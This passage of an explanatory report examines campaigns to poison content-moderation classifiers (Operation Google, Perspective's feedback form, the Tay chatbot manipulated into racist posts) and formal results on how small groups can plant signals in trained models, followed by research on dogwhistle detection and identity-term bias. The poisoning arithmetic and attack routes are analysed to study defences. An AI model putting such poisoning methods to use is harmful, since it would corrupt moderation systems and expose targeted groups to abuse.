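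Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw was training its models on millions of comments from the New York Times and Wikipedia. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes an early model from Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. Paid online workers labeled the more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments used to train it. According to Hosseini and colleagues, panels of ten people rated each comment for Perspective on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

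None of these accounts mentions posts from Twitter or 4chan, where the campaign took place. A participant would have had to post the code on a site that supplied Jigsaw with comments, Jigsaw would have had to select that comment for labeling, and the raters would have had to recognize it as abuse. Many raters probably would have, because the campaign's messages were often openly racist apart from the one substituted word.

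There is no evidence that Operation Google changed any score given by Conversation AI or Perspective. The New Statesman wrote at the time that the effect on the AI was unclear, and no later study cited here compared scores for "Google" before and after the campaign.

Couts predicted that the plan would fail, partly because Google did not use Conversation AI in its search engine. This is a strong objection, because even a badly poisoned model would have affected only the comment sections that used it. He also thought the system could distinguish racist uses of "Google" from other uses, but this overestimated it. According to the New Statesman, a journalist who tried it found that "I shit you not" scored 98 out of 100 as a personal attack. MIT Technology Review's *If Only AI Could Save Us from Ourselves* explains that the system compared single comments with learned patterns and did not follow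 the discussion around them. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, changing "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot" lowered a sentence's score only from 84 to 73 percent.

In early 2017, Perspective's demonstration site offered a more direct route by letting anyone type in a phrase, see its score and send feedback on it. Hosseini and colleagues took this to suggest that the model updated itself with the feedback. They warned that an attacker could submit false labels until certain abusive phrases received low scores, but they did not test the attack.

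Google's documentation supports part of their inference. Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* describes the command for sending feedback with the words "Suggest comment scores as training data". Another Google description of the service says users can submit corrections to improve Perspective over time. Neither description explains whether anyone checked the suggestions or how much weight they carried.

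Such a form would have suited Operation Google far better than Twitter did, because the user supplies both the text and the label. A hostile user could submit "I searched for it on Google" and mark it as toxic, whereas a rater would mark the same sentence as harmless. There is no evidence that anyone tried this either.

### Why common words resist

As with the spam filter, a common word would be much harder to poison than a rare one. If the training data contained 10,000 ordinary uses of a word, adding 100 campaign messages correctly labeled as abuse would make about 1 percent of its uses hostile. If it contained only 10 ordinary uses, the same 100 messages would make about 91 percent hostile.

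What the classifier learns from these figures depends on how common abuse is in the rest of the data. If one training message in ten is abusive, a word that is hostile 1 percent of the time is still a sign of a harmless message, while the word that is hostile 91 percent of the time is a strong sign of abuse.

The effect on a classifier depends on the word's form and on how often it appears in the training data, which may differ from how often people use it. "Google" is common as a company name and as a verb, but few people write the plural "the googles". A classifier that treats the plural as a separate word could learn that it is hostile without flagging the company's name. The campaign was therefore more likely to teach a classifier to recognize its code than to make Google censor its own name.

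Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, give a general formula for this kind of contest. They had in mind gig workers who coordinate to influence the platform that ranks them, and they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics is the same for trolls. A group adds some signal to its examples, such as a word or a hidden mark, and gives them all the label it wants the classifier to learn. If the classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then

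*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) · *ξ*

*α* is the share of the training data that comes from the group, and *ξ* (xi) is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. *S*(*α*) is the group's success rate, meaning how often the trained classifier gives a random message the group's chosen label after the signal is added.

The formula follows because an ideal classifier gives each kind of message the label that was most common for it in training. The group can lose only where ordinary examples with the signal outweigh its own, and the fraction in the formula limits how often that happens. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, presents the result in this form. The original analysis also covers imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part in 2024. Their sharper version of the result shows that success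 is easier when ordinary examples with the signal do not point strongly to a different label.

The term subtracted from 1 is the number of ordinary messages with the signal divided by the number of campaign messages. For the rare word, this is 10 divided by 100, so the group is guaranteed to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. For the common word, it is 10,000 divided by 100, so the formula gives −99, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 90 percent success with the common word would take ten campaign messages for every ordinary use, or 100,000 messages. Operation Google's most popular hashtag probably reached about 500 tweets on its best day.

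A negative result does not prove that an attack must fail. But the formula also favors Operation Google by assuming a strategy in which the group chooses the labels. To use that strategy, the campaign would have had to put "Google" into ordinary friendly messages and get them labeled as toxic. Its participants instead wrote racist messages and left the labeling to others.

Hardt and colleagues also analyse a group that cannot change labels and adds its signal only to examples that already have the label it wants. The guarantee of success then depends on *p*, a lower bound on the probability that any message has that label before the group acts. A message thanking someone for fixing a printer has almost no chance of being abusive, so *p* is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. A classifier could correctly learn that "Google" is a slur in a racist rant without learning to flag it in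 a message about a printer, which would not help the campaign.

Their experiments show how much control over labels matters. They trained a language model similar to BERT more than 2,000 times to predict freelancers' skills from their résumés. The signal was an unusual dash, inserted every 20 words. When the group could change both text and labels, it succeeded with less than 0.5 percent of the data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1 to 5 percent of all the data. Even then, it could get the skill among the model's predictions but could not reliably make it the top one. The dash was also an easy signal to plant because no ordinary résumé used it.

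*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) makes the theory more realistic by working with limited data. It finds that success rises in steps, because some versions of a signal are harder to plant than others. A version is hard to plant where other labels are much more common than the one the group wants. By that reasoning, "the googles" should be much easier to turn into a slur than "Google Maps".

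*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) reports single-group experiments in which the guaranteed success rate stayed at zero until the group supplied about 6 percent of the data, and stopped rising by about 16 percent. The résumé experiments succeeded with a far smaller share, so these guarantees can greatly understate what a group achieves in practice.

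Real campaigns are also less unified than the group in the original formula. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) studies several groups that each plant a signal in the same classifier, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives limits for groups whose data is noisy or competes with another group's. Operation Google had both problems, because its participants argued about the list of code words and pursued opposite aims. The platform's training method can also matter, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) extends the theory to differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one person's data.

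### Tay as a precedent

The New Statesman warned readers not to dismiss Operation Google, because 4chan had brought down Microsoft's chatbot Tay in a single day. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Tay's website had said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. This could give the impression that Twitter users retrained the chatbot in an afternoon.

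The evidence for that is thin. Tay posted many of the offensive tweets because users told it to "repeat after me", and a program can copy a sentence without learning anything from it. But copying does not explain why Tay, when asked whether the Holocaust had happened, answered that it was made up. That answer could have come from something Tay learned from users that day, from the text Microsoft had trained it on, or from the conversation itself.

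Microsoft's explanations do not show whether Tay's model changed in response to the tweets it received. A spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability".

Even if it did, Tay would be a weak precedent for Operation Google. Tay's users talked to it directly and saw within seconds whether a trick had worked, so they could repeat the ones that did. The people posting "Google" on Twitter had no known connection to the classifier they wanted to mislead and no way to tell whether it had learned anything.

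### Impersonation as a source of false lessons

In 2019, /pol/ users tried a different deception, impersonating Jews on social media. *Operation My Fellow Jews* (Fagan, 2021) traces the campaign to a thread of 16 August that called for "a massive movement of fake Jewish profiles". The thread drew 348 replies in under four hours. Participants swapped advice on generated profile pictures and untraceable phone numbers, then opened Twitter accounts under stereotypically Jewish names, many posing as rabbis. The accounts posted racist and sexist messages, attacks on Israel and boasts that Jews were superior to everyone else.

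Some participants wanted to make real Jews indistinguishable from the impostors. One predicted that Jews who supported Palestine would soon be accused of being from /pol/. Several Twitter users made the opposite mistake and blamed the fake accounts on Jewish Voice for Peace, a real anti-Zionist organization. Some of them later retracted the accusation.

The campaign was small. Fagan's team identified 37 fake accounts, most with fewer than 50 followers, but could not establish the full number because Twitter and the participants had deleted so many. Twitter began suspending accounts on the first day, and one participant complained that his had lasted ten minutes. By late August the campaign was fading. A year later, someone proposed a version aimed at Black people. The post got 23 replies, and Fagan's team found no accounts connected to it.

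Fagan does not report any effect on a classifier, and nothing in the record suggests that the participants sought one. But impersonation could mislead a classifier in a way that ordinary abuse does not. People who attack Jews usually write about them in the third person. The impostors wrote "we Jews" and "as a Jewish man", phrases that Jewish users use about themselves. Even if every label were correct, a classifier could learn to associate these phrases with abuse.

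Perspective had already shown a similar weakness without any such campaign. Fortune (2017) reported that it rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic, and a person familiar with Jigsaw explained that such phrases often appeared alongside offensive language in comments.

A small campaign could have more influence on the phrase "as a Jewish man" than Operation Google had on "Google". If each of the 37 accounts posted three abusive messages containing the phrase, a training set with only ten genuine uses would also have 111 abusive ones, about 92 percent of the total. Those messages would hardly affect the word "Jewish", which has thousands of ordinary uses.

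Suspending fake accounts quickly protects users, but the suspended accounts can also become training data. A classifier trained on them to recognize fake accounts might learn useful signs, such as a disposable phone number or a stolen photograph. It might also learn that a new account with a Jewish name and strong opinions about Israel is probably fake, which would make a real person who fits that description more likely to be suspended. To reduce this risk, a platform could label the fake accounts as impersonation, keep their messages out of the training data for its abuse classifier, and test both classifiers on accounts and messages from real Jewish users.

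## Dogwhistles: what classifiers miss and what blocking the code words costs

The people behind Operation Google invented a hostile meaning for an ordinary word and explained it on a public board. Most dogwhistles are better disguised, which makes them harder for a classifier to detect and harder for a platform to block without removing innocent messages.

### One sentence, two audiences

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) begin *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* with a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley said it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". They write that many listeners would take this as a complaint about worldly, well-traveled people, but others recognize "cosmopolitan" as a code word for Jews. They explain the difference with a model by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, in which a speaker's words convey both a message and what kind of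 person the speaker is. Insiders combine the two to reach the hostile meaning, while everyone else gets only the literal message. If someone objects, the speaker can say he meant nothing more.

This is a problem for a classifier that is given only the text of a post and no information about who wrote it. If a travel writer and a neo-Nazi post the same words about cosmopolitans, both posts get the same score.

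Not every dogwhistle is hateful. The phrase "wonder-working power" signals to some listeners that a politician is an Evangelical Christian, while others don't notice the signal. Other dogwhistles stand for a group, as the brand names in Operation Google did, or for an idea such as a conspiracy theory.

### The triple parentheses

The triple parentheses, also called the echo, are an antisemitic code made of punctuation. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported in June 2016 that the symbol came from a 2014 antisemitic podcast. According to *Echo (Parentheses)* by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, insiders read "(((Natalie Weiss)))" as marking the person as Jewish and "(((banker)))" as "Jewish banker". AJC, the American Jewish Committee, describes a browser extension that automatically put the parentheses around more than 8,000 names. The symbol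 gave people another way to target Jews with antisemitic messages and even death threats.

Search engines usually ignore punctuation, so people could not easily find the posts that tagged them. A classifier that strips punctuation before it scores a message would also miss the tag, because only an ordinary name would be left.

On 6 June 2016, ADL (2016) added the echo to its database of hate symbols and compared using it to painting antisemitic graffiti on a building. By then Jewish Twitter users had begun putting the parentheses around their own names, in what JTA called a show of solidarity with those under attack. AJC credits the journalist Yair Rosenberg with leading this. Non-Jewish allies joined in, and white nationalists responded by putting reversed parentheses around their own names. The symbol also had an older, friendly use. Arviv, Hanouna and Tsur, in *It's a Thin Line Between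 Love and Hate*, note that it can stand for a virtual hug, and that this ambiguity made its meaning hard to track.

A platform that blocked the symbol at that point would have blocked many of the people it wanted to protect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 hostile accounts use the echo and that 10,000 Jews and allies then add it to their display names. Within days, the hostile share of the accounts using it falls from 100 to 17 percent. Blocking could also affect each ally more than each hostile user. A hostile user writes the symbol in some messages, but a display name appears beside everything its owner posts, so a filter that reads display names could hide an ally's messages about football. A classifier trained in May on correctly labeled uses of the symbol would be wrong about most of the accounts using it in June.

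A better rule would compare the name inside the parentheses with the account that posted it. Natalie Weiss is probably protesting if she puts the parentheses around her own name, but a stranger who puts them around her name probably isn't. This rule would still fail for someone who quotes the abuse to report it. It would also protect impostors like the fake Jewish accounts of 2019, which could put the parentheses around their own invented names.

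### What the models did not know

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dogwhistles, mostly from the United States, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to explain 480 of these terms and variants, using 12 prompts for each. When the prompt neither defined a dogwhistle nor hinted that the term had a secret meaning, the model gave the hidden meaning 8.5 percent of the time. With both, it did so 54.3 percent of the time. But a moderator can give the hint only after somebody already suspects the word.

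The model did much worse with online dogwhistles than with those from speeches and other offline settings. Across all the prompts, it explained offline terms 56.0 percent of the time and online terms 29.4 percent of the time. When the researchers prompted it to list dogwhistles without naming any, it produced 69.4 percent of the offline terms in their glossary and only 12.9 percent of the online ones. It did worst with transphobic terms. The researchers suggest that many of these are recent, and that users often put them in profiles as emojis instead of writing them in posts.

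Their test of Perspective used 237 hateful sentences with a blank for the name of a group. Filling the blank with an ordinary name for the group, a slur or a dogwhistle gave 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with dogwhistles much less toxic than the same sentences with slurs or ordinary names.

Surprisingly, the slurs, especially the antisemitic ones, scored lower on average than the ordinary names. Perspective may not have recognized some of them as words for a group. If it gives a higher score to any hostile sentence that names a group it recognizes, part of the drop from "Jewish" to the dogwhistle "cosmopolitan" comes from losing the group's name. A fourth version of each sentence, with a neutral noun such as "dentists", would have shown how much.

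Perspective's scores estimate how likely a reader is to find a message toxic. Most readers do not know the code, so a low score for a dogwhistle can accurately predict their reaction and still let abuse through. Fixing this requires labels from people who know the hostile meaning, not more labels from readers who don't, and Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that insiders have little reason to share that meaning.

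A French example shows how such a mistake can enter training data. Some French online communities use "Suédois" ("Swedes") as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, to get past filters. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a comment that translates as "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes", presumably a sneer about what immigrants cost the state. The model's output described it as a price comparison, with "Swedes" possibly referring to the cost of living in Sweden.

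Delaval and colleagues used the model to help label 53,622 comments from a French forum. They automatically accepted a "non-toxic" label if the model judged a comment harmless or scored its toxicity at 3 or less out of 10, a rule that covered about 90 percent of the dataset. A comment that the model took for a remark about prices would probably pass, and a classifier trained on the labels would then learn that this use of "Suédois" is harmless. In a check on a balanced sample of 500 comments, human annotators agreed with the automatic labels almost every time. This supports the labels for ordinary insults but not for coded ones because, as the researchers acknowledge, an annotator who did not know this code would probably make the same mistake.

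Adding "Suédois" to a list of blocked words would catch the comment, but it would also silence Swedes and anyone discussing Sweden, even though the comment targets a different group.

### The price of a blocklist entry

Suppose people use a term 100,000 times in a month, and 2 percent of those uses are coded. Blocking the term removes 2,000 hostile messages and 98,000 innocent ones, or 49 innocent messages for each hostile one. Better filtering software can't change this ratio, because a block removes every use of the term. The block's precision, the share of removed messages that are hostile, therefore equals the term's base rate of 2 percent.

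A classifier that reads the rest of the message can do better. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *r*·*b* / (*r*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

The table shows what this means for the same 100,000 messages.

| | Hostile messages removed | Innocent messages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every use | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
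| Classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |

Even the better classifier is wrong about almost four in ten of the messages it removes. To get nine in ten removals right at the same recall, it could flag no more than about one in 550 innocent messages.

Real base rates vary widely. *Conversations About Jews on Twitter*, a report by ISCA at Indiana University, found that 10.7 percent of tweets containing the word "Jews" in 2020 were antisemitic. Blocking the word would therefore have removed about eight other tweets for every antisemitic one, including those in which Jews wrote about themselves. Carefully chosen search terms do better. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) collected posts using about 1,000 keywords that the research group ISD had built up over years of studying antisemitism, but only 30 to 50 percent of the matches were relevant.

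Blocking innocent uses of code words also affects some groups more than others. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the literal meanings of most terms in their glossary may be more common than the coded ones, giving "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as examples. Blocking those terms would mostly annoy people who talk about finance. But the glossary also contains words that extremists took from the groups they attack, such as "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. As with reclaimed slurs, members of the targeted group may account for many of the innocent uses of these words.

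### How much context helps

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tried to separate coded from innocent uses on a large scale. They searched Reddit comments and US Congressional records for the terms in the Mendelsohn glossary and found about 7 million matches. For a random sample of 100,000, they gave GPT-4 the term, its coded meaning and a set of sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used the code. They ran each question three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same, which left 16,550 examples of coded use. This figure doesn't show how often the terms are coded, because the Reddit comments came from 45 controversial forums and the method discards coded uses on which GPT-4's answers varied.

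GPT-4's precision was as high as 96.2 percent in a preliminary test on 124 hand-picked examples, but 85.3 percent when the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished dataset by hand. Some of the examples counted as errors were arguably correct, because the word was used as a dogwhistle, though not with the meaning given in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the precision on the finished dataset to 89.4 percent.

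Nearly all the remaining errors involved people who mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims feared the US campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. The model classified this as an Islamophobic dogwhistle. A platform that removed such messages would remove objections to prejudice, many probably written by members of the targeted group.

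Untrained people did worse than language models in a test of spotting dogwhistles. Kruk and colleagues asked 62 paid online workers whether sentences contained a dogwhistle, and half of the sentences did. The workers were right 66.8 percent of the time. On the same sentences, GPT-4 scored 85.0 percent without seeing any examples, and Google's Gemini scored 86.7 percent after seeing a few. A classifier trained on labels from untrained workers may therefore detect dogwhistles less accurately than an existing language model.

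More recent studies report similar errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight openly available models on 11,315 tweets, 17 percent of them antisemitic. It scored the models with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The best score was 0.66, from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was run 30 times on each tweet, with the majority answer used. If its precision and recall had been equal, it would have caught about 1,290 of the 1,953 antisemitic tweets and wrongly flagged about 660 others.

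The prompts worked best when they told the model to look for sarcasm and criticism, to consider whether the author was spreading antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to consider the author's attitude to Jews. Even so, the models wrongly flagged quotations, news-style reports and critical opinions. They also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that happened to spell a slur, and a personal name that resembled the same slur. The models were still reacting to the look of a word, much as a blocklist does, and these mistakes had little to do with subtle codes.

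de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels, using 19.4 million posts. Experts judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and the models had to say which ones were in-group language. The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 64.4 percent for Stormfront and 80.0 percent for Incels.

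Despite this gap, the model improved on guesswork far more for Stormfront than for Incels. The experts had accepted 1,401 of the Incels words but only 399 of the Stormfront words, so a program that accepted every word would have scored about 63 percent on Incels and 23 percent on Stormfront. Giving the model example posts raised its recall but lowered its precision, perhaps because almost any word looks suspicious in an extremist's post. The same examples helped much more with explaining words already known to be in-group language. With ten posts, 90.3 percent of the definitions for Incels were correct, compared with 44.7 percent without context. Such a model could help a moderator who already suspects a word.

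Posts can also use in-group language without being abusive. One Incels post in the study advises readers to exercise for their looks and health. A platform that treated every word on the experts' list as a violation would remove that post.

Coded language with no extremist purpose shows the base-rate problem most clearly. Some Chinese-speaking users of Google Maps hide complaints inside reviews that look friendly or meaningless. "Newspaper eat", for instance, translates two characters that sound like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and tested how well five models could find the coded ones.

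| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 68% |

About 12 percent of the reviews in the collection were coded, because the researchers had searched for them. In an ordinary batch of 5,391 restaurant reviews, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35 percent. If the models classified the whole collection, DeepSeek's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.1 percent of the uncoded reviews. At that rate, in 100,000 ordinary reviews, it would find about 280 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only 8 percent of its flags would be correct. The actual share would probably be somewhat higher, because some of the uncoded reviews were in the collection because they resembled coded ones.

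The best models available at the end of 2026 are stronger than all of these and probably recognize more codes and make fewer crude mistakes, but they still cannot tell from a single sentence whether its author is a travel writer or a neo-Nazi. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, found that models had a limited grasp of antisemitic symbolism even when they were given descriptions of incidents instead of the original posts. Clear definitions helped most with antisemitic rhetoric, which suggests that some of the remaining errors come from vague instructions and are fairly easy to fix.

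### How codes spread and change

Benzoni followed antisemitic vocabulary across more than 15 platforms, using a dataset of about 305,000 posts collected between September 2025 and March 2026. He describes a process he calls "lexical laundering", in which a word starts on 4chan or a similar forum and people who use both the forum and a larger platform carry it across. Others then pick it up without knowing where it came from. Insiders keep the original meaning, and they can deny it more easily as more people use the word innocently.

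His main example is "goyslop". On 4chan it referred to a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites feed everyone else unhealthy processed food. Through 2023 the word hardly left the forums. In late 2025 it surged on X and spread to Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky, helped by health and wellness accounts. One creator used it in 37 videos in six months. Many people now mean only junk food, or mass-produced entertainment, and one user on X complained that the word had become so popular that it had lost its original meaning. A candidate for governor of Florida applied it to school cafeteria food. When challenged, he first claimed not to know what it meant and then said he had used it because it was funny. (He denies being antisemitic.)

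Blocking a code word is most precise early on, when nearly everyone who uses it is hostile, but few moderators have heard of it then and few people see it. By the time the word is common enough to attract attention, a smaller share of the people using it are hostile. A classifier trained on the early posts has the same problem, because it keeps classifying the word as hostile after most users have stopped meaning it that way.

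Other terms spread differently. Compounds built on a homophobic slur stayed mostly on 4chan, with nearly three-quarters of their uses there, apparently because nobody could pass them off as innocent. "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, stayed on the forums for years and then rose sharply on X from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began. The suffix "-maxxing" came from incel forums, became ordinary slang for improving something, and now turns up in new antisemitic compounds. De Kock and colleagues found that 570 of the 1,401 Incels terms contained one of seven common pieces, "maxx" among them. A classifier that splits words into parts could learn these pieces and recognize new compounds, but it might also flag teenagers' posts about skin care.

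Benzoni's study began with known keywords, so it can show how familiar codes spread but not how many unfamiliar ones there are. Comparisons between platforms are also rough, because some gave much more access to their data than others.

Much of the coded language on TikTok consists of emojis and numbers. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments on one Daily Mail video, viewed 70 million times, of Elon Musk's speech and gesture at the January 2025 inauguration events. They found 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter, and 271, which refers to the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust. Some users explained to others how to use the codes correctly, so the comments served to recruit people as well as to hide meaning.

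The same study shows how easily a reader looking for codes can find too many. One comment put the number 23 next to a DNA emoji. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe suggest it might refer to white superiority, because W is the twenty-third letter. They may be right, but the number could also refer to the 23 pairs of human chromosomes.

The problem appears to extend well beyond one video. Worldcrunch reports that in three days, two researchers found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts promoting far-right codes. VOX-Pol's *Hollow-Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* (2026) describes a network of more than 43,000 videos connected with Agartha, a mythical kingdom inside the earth that some white supremacists have adopted. The videos mix attractive imagery with irony and split-second glimpses of extremist symbols. Text classifiers would miss most of that, and a search for "Agartha" would also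 catch people who simply like the myth.

Words can also turn hostile without any campaign. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that "little fairy", once a Chinese compliment for a beautiful woman, is now widely used as a misogynistic insult. People writing in Chinese also replace sensitive words with characters that sound the same, so a filter that checks only for the usual characters misses them.

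### Should platforms act on code words?

Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe reasonably argue that hate and conspiracy theories will keep spreading if platforms cannot remove coded language. People choose these codes to evade the rules, so a platform that acts only on explicit words gives an advantage to anyone willing to learn the codes. The people targeted usually know what the words mean, even if the moderators do not. TikTok's rules already forbid the code words, symbols and audio trends that hate groups use to communicate without seeming hateful.

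Benzoni also wants platforms to act, but not by using word lists, because new terms appear too quickly to list. He expects systems that compare meanings to fail too, because successful code words blend in with ordinary talk about food or entertainment. This is a little too pessimistic given his own results. ISD sorted the keyword matches using a language model with a detailed definition of antisemitism, and the model reached an F1 of 0.87 against hand-labeled posts. That is good enough to help a moderator, at least when keywords have already narrowed the search.

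A more basic objection is that a tool for detecting hidden meanings would work on anyone who hides them. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that many people use coded language to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalized groups may use it for their own safety. The reviewers on Google Maps had a similar but less serious reason to use it, since frank complaints can bring social pressure or retaliation.

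The two sides also differ over people who repeat a code without understanding it. In 2023, many TikTok users joined a "gnome hunting" meme without noticing its antisemitic message. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that some later deleted their videos and apologized. Kruk and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether such unintended uses count as dogwhistles. A rule that required hostile intent would leave most of the gnome videos up, while a rule based on effects would punish users who had been fooled. A notice explaining the meme would have suited these users better than either rule.

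Publicity can make a code useless. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon denounced it as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who used Horton's name shifted from very conservative to more liberal, and the name stopped working as a dogwhistle. But a platform cannot count on this. After the echo became widely known in June 2016, some of its users reversed the parentheses.

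Much of the disagreement depends on what a platform does with a flagged message. In the example of 100,000 messages, the better classifier flagged 980 innocent ones. Deleting them would do serious harm. Sending them to a reviewer who knows the code would mostly just take time, and if the platform left them up but didn't recommend them, their authors would lose some reach.

Benzoni suggests watching for old forum words that suddenly become common on large platforms, and for the accounts that bring them there. This could warn moderators while most uses are still hostile, and it would give them evidence about the speaker that a single sentence lacks. It would need care, because Jewish organizations and researchers who document antisemitism also post words from 4chan publicly, and an automatic search for accounts that spread these words could easily rank their accounts near the top.

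## Perspective and the flagging of identity words, dialect and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can flag a group's ordinary words even when nobody uses them as code. The best-documented example is Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective. Jigsaw published data, methods and some of its own failures, which few competitors have done, so the volume of criticism does not mean Perspective was worse than other classifiers.

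### What a Perspective score means

Websites send comments to Perspective, which scores each one from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related qualities such as threats and insults. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and published documents to work out how Jigsaw built Perspective. Workers hired through the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower rated the training comments without seeing the conversation around each one. Jigsaw trained a second set of models on 16 million comments that moderators at the New York Times had already approved or rejected.

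Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the workers' labelling instructions were looser, because either rudeness or the likely effect on the discussion was enough for a toxic label. Jigsaw did not document who the workers were, so outsiders cannot tell how many belonged to the groups that the comments discussed.

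Because the score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in normal traffic. If 80 percent of the comments scoring 0.8 in that collection are toxic, the odds are 4 to 1. On an otherwise similar news site where 2 percent of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × (0.02/0.98), or about 0.08 to 1, so only about 8 percent of the comments with that score would be toxic.

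Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). The Spanish newspaper El País used it to warn readers before they posted a comment. It was also part of Coral, comment software whose customers included the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Jigsaw advised against letting it moderate without human involvement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it, and report that Google and other companies used it to filter toxic text out of language-model training data.

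Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says it will close at the end of the month. The notice cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun old tests, although Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Those scores only show how the model behaved when they were collected, because Jigsaw retrained it over the years, sometimes without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known test set with a later version, the number of texts labeled toxic fell by 49 percent.

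### How correct labels teach a false lesson

Early versions of Perspective gave high scores to other harmless sentences besides "I am a gay black woman." Jigsaw slides published by Data Council show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." A sentence explaining that a Muslim is someone who practices Islam scored 0.46.

Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments by Wikipedia editors, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The table gives the paper's counts for some identity terms. The last column is calculated from those counts, assuming that 9.6 percent of the training comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set.

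| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its uses in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

On these figures, about 640 comments contained the word "gay", and about 370 of them were toxic. Even if every label was correct, the word would end up raising a comment's score. At the start of training, the classifier has no information about the word. Whenever it scores an abusive comment too low, training adjusts it to score similar comments higher, and many of those abusive comments contain "gay". The 270 or so harmless comments have the opposite effect, but there are fewer of them.

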